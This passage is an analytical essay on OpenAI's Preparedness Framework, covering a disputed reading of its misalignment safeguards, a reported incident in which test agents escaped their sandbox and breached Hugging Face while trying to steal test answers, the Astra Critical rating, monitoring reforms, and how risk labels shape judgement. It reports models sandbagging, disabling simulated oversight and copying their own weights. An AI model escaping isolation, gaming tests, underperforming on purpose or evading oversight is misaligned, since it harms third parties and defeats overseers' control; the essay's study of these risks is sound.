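The critics' interpretation follows the safeguards column. OpenAI wrote "require" there and added conditions where it wanted them, such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment", but it added none about autonomy. An employee checking the table for what a High cybersecurity model needs would conclude that misalignment safeguards are compulsory once the company uses the model widely.

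OpenAI's interpretation relies on the connection between the columns. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and staff are supposed to identify how a risk could arise before choosing safeguards against it. In the High cybersecurity row, the only risk that clearly involves a misaligned model arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If a model lacks that autonomy, there is no such risk for the safeguard to address.

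OpenAI's reading of the table is reasonable, but it makes part of the framework nearly redundant. The potential response for long-range autonomy already includes a misalignment safeguards report when an autonomous model is High in any tracked category. On this reading, the cybersecurity row requires much the same thing under the same condition. OpenAI could answer that the response was only "potential" and that the cybersecurity row made it a requirement.

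The appendix cited in that row is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's interpretation. It lists claims that staff can use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", for which the suggested evidence is tests of long-range autonomy that "show the model cannot act autonomously". Under the appendix, a lack of autonomy is therefore one way to satisfy the requirement, but OpenAI treated it as a reason the requirement didn't apply.

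Under the appendix, staff have to write down the argument that a model lacks autonomy, support it with tests and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group as part of a safeguards report. OpenAI's interpretation requires a safeguards report on misalignment only if the model demonstrates autonomy. I think the critics read the text more accurately, mainly because of the appendix, although the phrase "in conjunction with" gives OpenAI a real argument.

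OpenAI considered the question before the release. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests hadn't shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But the appendix calls for tests that show a model can't act autonomously, which is a much stronger finding.

### What OpenAI could measure

OpenAI had no test that could have supported that stronger finding. It wrote that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to the LessWrong essay *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent on the second version of that benchmark, up from 64 percent for its predecessor. Without a threshold, neither score shows whether a model has long-range autonomy.

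The system card also contains evidence on both sides. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI's own exercises, which required the model to carry out complete attacks on a simulated network, suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The model succeeded in 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with about 53 percent for its predecessor.

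The security company Irregular tested whether the model could plan and carry out attacks in several stages, and it solved none of the challenges. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes asked for hints or gave up, against its instructions, and the testers had to tell it to continue. Some of the simulated networks also lacked the active defences of a real target. The evidence suggests that the model could work alone for a long time in some conditions, but doesn't establish that it could complete a serious attack without help.

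In the same document, OpenAI assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it hadn't seen proof of it. The LessWrong essay praised the cybersecurity decision and argued that OpenAI should have applied the same rule to autonomy. On that view, OpenAI needed the safeguards even if it interpreted the table correctly.

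OpenAI could reply that a risk requiring two capabilities is less likely than a risk requiring one. Suppose that a model has a 60 percent chance of being High in cybersecurity and a 40 percent chance of having long-range autonomy. If the two are unrelated, the chance that it has both is

$$0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$$

or 24 percent. If the capabilities tend to occur together, as seems likely, the chance is higher and could reach 40 percent. Either figure would easily justify safeguards if a missed danger is 50 times as costly as a needless precaution. The need for two capabilities lowers the risk, but it doesn't justify waiting for proof of one of them.

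When OpenAI created the Research Category, it promised to work on better measurements for it. Ten months had passed since then, according to the essay. OpenAI hadn't missed a deadline, because it had never set one for Research Categories. But the lack of a test favoured releasing models without the safeguard.

OpenAI kept a section on misalignment and internal deployment in the system cards for its next major models, *GPT-5.4 Thinking* and *GPT-5.5*. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained for long tasks and available to only a limited number of employees. The model had failed in new ways that the company's existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. It also noted that a persistent model has more opportunities to take an unwanted action, which is a good reason to measure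 persistence before using the model widely.

### The Hugging Face incident

Over a weekend in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased model (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test.

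The agents acted without supervision for more than a day. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system, which raised an alert at the point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

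Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.6 System Card*. If the model also had long-range autonomy, OpenAI would have needed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use under its own interpretation from February.

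The incident fits OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy quite well. The agents carried out a long series of actions that ended in a cyberattack on a real company, and no human directed the attack. Some doubt remains because the definition concerns what a single model can do, and two models took part. The breach also did far less damage than the severe harm the framework is meant to prevent. But the framework gives a cyberattack as its example of what an autonomous model might do. After July, it would have been hard for OpenAI to say it had seen no evidence of the capability in its newest models.

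OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. In its August post on pacing development, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it had considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every case in which a model used tools.

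The July incident shows that OpenAI's models could become autonomous enough to attack a real company before OpenAI had a settled way to measure that autonomy. It doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the models involved were newer, and a capability they had in July may have been missing from a weaker model in February.

It is also unclear whether the disputed safeguard would have prevented the breach. OpenAI's table required misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", but the agents escaped during a test. On a strict reading, the requirement disputed in February didn't cover the July breach. A company could have thoroughly protected its employees' everyday use of a model and still left its test environments exposed.

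A broader safeguard might have worked, though. OpenAI's replay suggests that its new monitoring system would have given staff more than a day to intervene, but the company designed the system after it knew what had happened. A better test came in September, when a model in training gained access to the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today.

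### Astra and the promise to halt

Some experts thought the models in the July incident had also reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. Johnston agreed that a plain reading pointed to Critical, but noted that OpenAI's definition requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels". The attack might not have involved the most severe flaws.

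OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a different model, Astra. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra and said that the model had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. *Path to Astra* describes tests in which the model found flaws in a web browser and a well-protected operating system and combined them into working attacks.

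The table lists what OpenAI reported and did, for comparison with its promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified a Critical standard.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It couldn't rule out Critical for Astra | Slowed work on Astra and paused activities that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Astra might be Critical | Reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold; some Astra training continued |
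| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold | Described the safeguards needed during development and before release |
| 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days |
| 18 November | It was still strengthening its safeguards | Described a safety review at each stage; was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company planned to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. However, the framework uses the word "halt" rather than "slow". On 18 August, OpenAI said that some Astra training and testing met its new security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

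Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the promise took effect. If a model is Critical only once OpenAI has determined that it is, the halt wasn't due until 1 September. By then, OpenAI had new security rules in place, and in the same post as the rating, it said its Critical safeguards had to prevent malicious users from exploiting Astra's abilities and Astra from taking unauthorized actions. On this reading, OpenAI never had a confirmed Critical model without a standard for it.

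If "cannot rule out" was enough, as it had been for the High rating in February, OpenAI should have begun the halt on 7 August. It was still introducing stricter controls that day, and its pause was only partial. OpenAI could argue that the work it continued already met a Critical standard, but it didn't say at the time that its new security rules were that standard.

Under the first reading, a developer could also avoid a halt altogether by waiting to confirm the rating until it had written the standard. OpenAI may not have done this on purpose, and it paused a good deal of work before confirming anything, but its wording would allow it. A stricter rule would start the halt when the company first finds that it can't rule out the Critical level.

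In other respects, OpenAI did more than the framework required. The two-week pause in August covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. The framework didn't require a pause for models below the Critical level, or the 11-day stop in September, which the Chinese technology site ITHome reported. These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept delays after an alarming event, but weaker evidence about its written promise, because it decided the scope and length of each pause as it went along.

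On the day of the rating, OpenAI said it planned to release the model soon but would limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). At the Critical level, long-range autonomy was no longer a separate condition for misalignment safeguards. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can attack well-protected systems without human help, which already requires it to be fairly autonomous.

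### Where autonomy stands now

In its August post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the breach.

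OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework as of late November 2026. The April 2025 version still lists long-range autonomy as a Research Category and has the original wording in the disputed row. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have issued the clarification it promised in February either.

It is also somewhat unclear who is responsible for this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

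OpenAI has changed its practice more clearly than its written categories. Since August, it has required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. It monitors every use of Astra that involves tools. If an alert suggests a serious breach and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

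OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without access to the live internet. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, when it knows least about how a model will behave, and more on the model's alignment once employees and customers use it. It also monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

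That last rule covers much of the February dispute and doesn't depend on long-range autonomy. Staff can easily check whether a model has access to tools, even if they disagree about whether it could carry out an attack alone. OpenAI could have written the rule this way in April 2025, when it already knew it couldn't measure autonomy well.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity, which may help explain why it didn't adopt the rule earlier. Requiring monitoring only for models that can act alone would let the company avoid this extra computing for other models, but it would need to be able to tell which models can act alone.

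The November post is also less binding than a framework. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about moving a model to the next stage, and a company can change practices described in a post without revising a formal threshold. Until OpenAI publishes the new framework, outsiders can't tell whether it will keep the rule about tools, set separate thresholds for long-range autonomy or leave the category in the research class.

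### How much depended on the label

OpenAI's response to inconclusive test results mattered more to the July breach than the "Research Category" label did. If OpenAI had moved long-range autonomy to the tracked class in 2025, it would still have needed a test for it, and the proxy tests it had in February were inconclusive. Even with the same label, OpenAI could have required safeguards until it had shown that a model lacked the capability.

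After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, Free Press Journal reported. Anthropic has no class like OpenAI's Research Categories, so that classification alone can't explain such incidents. Both companies had given capable models a way to reach systems outside the test.

Outsiders can see the February dispute largely because OpenAI had published a detailed rule. If a developer promises only "appropriate" safeguards, critics have no table to compare with its system card, and the developer may never face a similar accusation. The LessWrong essay warned that California's law could therefore punish OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. The essay still argued that OpenAI had broken the law, but said that fines in the millions probably would not delay a release by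 even a day.

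## Does calling a risk speculative understate it?

People who object to labels such as "speculative", "exploratory" and "research category" may be making any of three claims: that the label makes readers think the risk is smaller, that it leads developers to apply weaker safeguards, or that the risk is larger than the label suggests.

These claims need different evidence. Researchers could test the effect on readers by showing people the same description of a risk under different labels. To test the effect on safeguards, they would have to compare risks that differ only in their label, which is hard because developers tend to choose the softer labels for risks they understand poorly. To find out whether a risk is larger than its label suggests, they would need an independent estimate of the risk and some agreement about what the label implies. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI attaches a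 probability to its label, so one reader may take "exploratory" to mean a chance of 1 in 10 and another 1 in 10,000.

### How labels affect judgement

Experiments on health advice give indirect evidence of how readers may interpret the word "speculative". In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. In the first of two experiments, everyone saw the same figures, but the graphic described the evidence behind them as either high or low in quality or certainty. People who saw the "low" label rated eye protection as less effective than people who saw the "high" label did, with averages of 4.16 and 4.64 on a seven-point scale.

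The difference is fairly small, and the label described a protective measure rather than a danger. If people treat dangers the same way, a "low" label should make a danger seem smaller, but they might instead find a poorly understood danger more frightening. Schneider and colleagues also found that people who saw no label reacted as though the evidence was strong. Removing the word "exploratory" might therefore lead readers to think a developer knows more than it does.

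Brown University (2011) reported experiments in which people who received weak evidence for a prediction considered it less likely than people who received no evidence. According to the model in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2022), this should happen only when listeners think a speaker is trying to persuade them and would lead with the strongest argument available. They then take a weak argument as a sign that nothing better exists. On this account, a campaigner who warns of catastrophe and cites one odd laboratory result is more likely to lower people's estimate of the risk than a developer that lists the same result in a routine report.

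A label can also change a decision without changing anyone's estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a statement is true from the analyst's confidence in the basis for it. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Analysts were virtually certain the site was military. But they couldn't find the other parts of a weapons programme, so Hayden could offer that conclusion only with "low confidence". Bush said this made an attack very hard to justify, and decided against one.

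It is reasonable to want solid evidence of a threat before bombing another country. A developer needs less evidence to justify a safeguard such as monitoring its own model, because that burdens other people much less.

How a label affects safeguards depends on the rules each framework sets for it. OpenAI's research class normally brings no safeguards of its own, so a risk in that class formally gets less protection. Google, however, attached more duties to misalignment when it moved that risk to a nominally lower class.

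### The case that the labels understate

Weak evidence is different from a low probability. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, an analyst gives a candidate a 50 percent chance of winning an election. She may have done a rigorous study that shows a tie, or she may know nothing about the race. Similarly, a developer that calls a risk speculative has described the evidence for it without showing that the risk is small. Even a small probability can justify safeguards if the harm is large enough.

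Most of the dangers people can imagine never happen, so when the evidence for a risk is weak, a low starting estimate of its likelihood is often reasonable. How low it should be depends on whether anyone can describe a credible path to the harm and on how hard people have looked for signs of it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that policymakers who rely only on existing evidence will neglect problems that are hard to study. For example, developers can easily notice when a language model makes openly hostile statements about a group of people and train it to stop, but models trained this way still show subtler biases in the words and associations they use. A company that counted only hostile statements would think it had solved the problem. OpenAI's measurability criterion could cause a similar mistake if people assumed that risks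 outside the tracked class were smaller than those inside it.

But an unreliable test is not much of an improvement. Casper and colleagues themselves cite a review which found that many safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability. A developer that rushed out a test for deception, just to move deception into the tracked class, might end up with a test that does the same.

A clean record can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Yet even if every flight had carried a 28 percent chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would have been

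$$0.72^9 \approx 0.05$$

or about one in 20. Millions of uninterrupted safe uses of a chatbot are much better evidence than nine flights, but only about similar uses of similar models.

The "evidence dilemma" described by Bengio and colleagues is most serious for irreversible harms. Their first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that waiting for evidence could "make mitigation impossible" if AI capabilities advanced suddenly. Older industries became safer by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that an irreversible or global disaster would remove the chance to learn.

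Google DeepMind accepts much of this argument. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it rejects "observe and mitigate" as a strategy for severe harms, but concedes that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. It therefore deals with some risks now and defers others until it knows more about the relevant capabilities. Deferral is safer if AI improves gradually, because milder problems should then appear before severe ones. Google DeepMind thinks large jumps are unusual as long as computing power and other inputs grow steadily. But Bengio and colleagues say that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

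Even a gradual warning may come too late. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build and test, and the first signs of a danger appear six months before the danger itself, the developer has to start work a year before seeing any sign. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about loss of control, which they say could require substantial preparation despite the uncertainty. The need for lead time is a good reason to build safeguards early, but a weaker reason to impose them on users early. A developer could start the work while still calling the risk exploratory.

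The last argument is that developers have a motive to call risks speculative, because a developer with fewer risks on its list has fewer promises to keep. Casper and colleagues describe how other industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024 members of Congress opposed a California AI bill partly because of its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

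AI companies also control much of the evidence. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, according to Casper and colleagues. They add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court.

We can't judge how large a risk is from people's motives, however. The warnings proved right in all the historical examples, and a fair comparison would include false alarms. Developers may also benefit from dramatic warnings that make their products seem powerful. Casper and colleagues themselves caution against treating everyone who calls for more evidence as a single camp.

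They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about process, such as registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. They accept that too little evidence can justify postponing the limits, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise recommends carefully designed policy as a way to speed up scientific understanding.

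Critics may object that the paperwork is a burden and that the results could lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. If developers applied the same principle to their frameworks, they would have to investigate each risk in a research class by a deadline. OpenAI's research class does not require this.

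### The case for cautious labels

Estimates of unprecedented risks can be little better than guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make this argument about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no similar past events from which to estimate the risk of extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact without having observed one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

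Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38 percent. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave at least 12 percent and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less.

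A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't show whether their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate, because someone could habitually rate one-in-a-million risks at 1 percent and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts except that she never goes below 1 percent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

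If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is negligible, and Narayanan and Kapoor would need evidence for their own view that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They answer that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a strong argument against government bans, but it matters less for a company deciding how to monitor its own model. They also accept that forecasts may help companies. Many of the harms in safety frameworks, such as a large cyberattack, have closer precedents than extinction does.

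A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus gave a different reply in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that stated probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress accurately. This works for questions answered within a few years, but it can't show who was right about extinction.

Another problem is that any harm can dominate a calculation if someone imagines it large enough. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people comes to eight expected deaths. If we also count 10 million billion people who might otherwise live in the future, the figure rises to about 10 million. A far-fetched scenario could then take priority over every ordinary danger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

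A developer can avoid the worst of this by ignoring harms that have no credible way of happening and by refusing to count unlimited numbers of future people. Many of the disputed AI risks would still count, because researchers have at least seen some of the relevant behaviour in experiments. But a made-up probability is still a poor basis for an expensive decision. It is safer to look for measures that are worthwhile across the range of reasonable estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and developers should also check that these policies would help enough if the risk is high.

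Another drawback of precautions is that they may take attention from harms that are already happening. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented. If a company has ten safety researchers and assigns six to work on hidden goals in future models, only four are left for these problems. One could check whether this happens by comparing a company's staffing before and after it adds a risk to its list. The two kinds of work also overlap, since monitoring and incident reports can reveal both familiar and new dangers.

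People whose job is to find threats may also find too many. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over 40 countries and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. A company's safety team might have the same tendency. But two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance, so it may be easier to improve a team's estimates than to compensate for their errors with a softer label such as "speculative".

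Developers can also overstate a model's risk by attributing to it a danger that would exist without it. Meta's "uniquely enable" test guards against this mistake, but it can lead developers to understate the risk instead.

The best argument for a label like "exploratory" is that it shows the evidence is weak. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts concluded that Saddam Hussein was probably pursuing nuclear weapons, but the published reports didn't make clear how much this conclusion depended on assumptions about his past behaviour. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote Michael Morell, a former senior intelligence official, who thought the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask rigorously how confident they were. A developer that announced a 2.7 percent risk of deceptive alignment without explaining where the number came from would risk the same mistake. But if "exploratory" is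 the only rating readers see, they may treat it as a rating of likelihood or severity as well as of evidence.

### Which hypothetical risks have appeared?

Several risks that frameworks label tentatively have become less hypothetical. The table compares them with biological weapons, which OpenAI has always tracked. Most of the laboratory findings come from Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in a June 2026 preprint that AI systems were more persuasive than experts, and the trial with novices is by Hong and colleagues.

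| Risk | Earlier label | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | OpenAI Research Category | Agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction |
| Sandbagging | OpenAI Research Category | In experiments, models scored lower when told that high scores would bring restrictions |
| Undermining safeguards | OpenAI Research Category | In laboratory tests, models disabled simulated oversight |
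| Autonomous replication | OpenAI Research Category | In a laboratory, a model copied what it was told were its own weights, but models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers |
| Harmful manipulation | "Exploratory" at Google | AI systems out-persuaded expert humans; real misuse was documented but not widespread |
| Dramatic acceleration of AI research | Beyond ASL-3, in tiers Anthropic once called "speculative" | Anthropic said it had met its threshold |
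| Biological weapons | OpenAI Tracked Category | Models gave expert-level laboratory advice, but a trial with novices was inconclusive |

None of these risks has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale the frameworks are meant to prevent, but some behaviour that developers labelled cautiously has appeared quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents still lost track of their progress on long tasks and couldn't sustain the independent operation that loss of control would require. The Hugging Face breach came seven months after the cutoff for their evidence. It fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but it shows how soon a statement about what models can't do may need revising.

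Judging by the table, the labels also seem to be a poor guide to which risk will appear first. Biological weapons have one of the firmest labels, but the feared attack hasn't happened, while long-range autonomy, which is in the research class, has already produced a real incident. This would make sense if the labels mainly reflect how well developers can define and test a risk. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because a modest incident is enough to count autonomy as realised, while biological weapons would need a mass-casualty attack.

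A count of warnings that came true can be very misleading if people forget the ones that didn't. Suppose people warned of 100 dangers and eight appeared. If everyone remembers those eight but only four of the others, the warnings seem to have been right two times in three instead of eight times in 100. Researchers also search hardest for dangers that somebody has already named, and they may design experiments to provoke the behaviour they are looking for. In one of the tests in which a model disabled its oversight, researchers had told it to achieve its goal "at all costs".

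Other effects make the risks look smaller. Safeguards may have prevented some harms, companies may have kept incidents private, and evidence of help with nuclear weapons would probably be classified. No one would be left to record human extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that even a complete record of deaths caused by AI would describe current technology. It would probably suggest a very low chance of extinction but would reveal little about the future systems that people worry about.

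A fairer test would use a dated list of risks, criteria set in advance for when each risk has appeared, and outside judges. OpenAI's five Research Categories from April 2025 could serve as a small list, but anything researchers had already demonstrated by then shouldn't count as a prediction that came true. Five risks over 19 months are too few to show that calling a risk speculative generally understates it.

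### Forecasts of capability and harm

There is some evidence that AI is improving faster than experts expect. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A developer that relies on typical expert forecasts may therefore set its alerts too late or postpone a safeguard it will soon need.

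But forecasts of capability are not forecasts of harm. For a harm that requires a certain capability, the probability is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{capability})$$

where the last term is the chance of harm once the capability exists. Suppose experts give a capability a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and the chance of severe harm if it arrives is 1 percent. The overall risk is 0.1 percent. If the experts should have said 30 percent, the risk triples to 0.3 percent, but we have learned nothing about whether 1 percent was right. An earlier arrival might raise that figure by leaving less time to prepare, or lower it if the same capability helps defenders.

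Experts could therefore underestimate progress and still overestimate the chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to work on it and to forecast its risks, which would push estimates up. The two view capability forecasts more favourably, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But a capability forecast may also mean less than it seems to. Metaculus users gave AI a 96 percent chance of reaching "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

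### Labels that separate likelihood, severity and evidence

A single word can't describe how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how much is known about it. Bengio and colleagues convey more in one sentence, describing loss of control as having uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity. Other fields have more formal methods of describing risk.

The table applies several of these to the risk that a model deceives its developer and causes severe harm within five years. The ratings are invented for a hypothetical assessor whose best estimate is 3 percent but who would consider anything from 0.1 to 15 percent reasonable.

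| Method | Rating of the risk | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One-word label | "Exploratory" | Likelihood and severity |
| American intelligence phrases | "Almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) | Severity and strength of evidence |
| Evidence grade, as in medicine | "Low" | Likelihood and severity |
| Probability ranges with confidence | 1 to 5 percent with low confidence; 0.1 to 15 percent with high confidence | Severity |
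| Probability with three ratings of confidence | 3 percent; unreliable evidence; wide disagreement; new tests could change the estimate a lot | Severity |
| Three-part label | Likelihood 0.1 to 15 percent; severity in the thousands of deaths; weak evidence, mostly from laboratories | The reasoning behind the ratings |

American intelligence analysts have to use standard phrases with fixed numerical ranges. "Very likely", for example, means 80 to 95 percent, as *Individuals vs. BARD* explains. The standard phrase may understate the danger of a rare catastrophe, because few people would say there was "almost no chance" of a plane crashing if the chance was 3 percent. Readers also interpret the phrases differently. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports that research from 2019 found the American scheme didn't produce the shared understanding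 that such important messages need, though the scoring in that research may have been too strict. A developer would do better to state a risk's probability in numbers.

The two-range method follows one that *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* proposed for climate change reports. An assessor can be more confident in a wide range than in a narrow one, so publishing both shows how much precision the evidence supports. A developer could use the wide range for decisions where a mistake would be disastrous and the narrow one for routine planning.

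The three ratings of confidence come from Friedman and Zeckhauser, who ask how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how much new information could change the estimate. In their experiments, national security professionals took all three into account when judging high-stakes decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of extinction from AI rest on unreliable evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk range widely.

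The rating for new information especially helps a developer decide whether to wait. If a six-month experiment could lower the estimate from 3 percent to nearly zero or raise it to 30 percent, it makes sense to run the experiment before paying for a very costly safeguard, and to use cheaper ones in the meantime. If no feasible experiment would change the estimate much, the developer gains little by waiting.

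Of these methods, only the three-part label includes severity. A developer could use it to base safeguards on likelihood and severity, and a research deadline on how weak the evidence is. If the evidence improved, its rating could then change without making the harm seem more or less serious.

The developer would still choose the ratings, so outsiders would need to see its reasons. Readers might also discount the whole risk if they saw the words "weak evidence", much as Schneider and colleagues found with eye protection. Before adopting the label, a developer could check this by showing one group of readers the single word and another the three ratings, then asking each group how likely and how serious they think the risk is.
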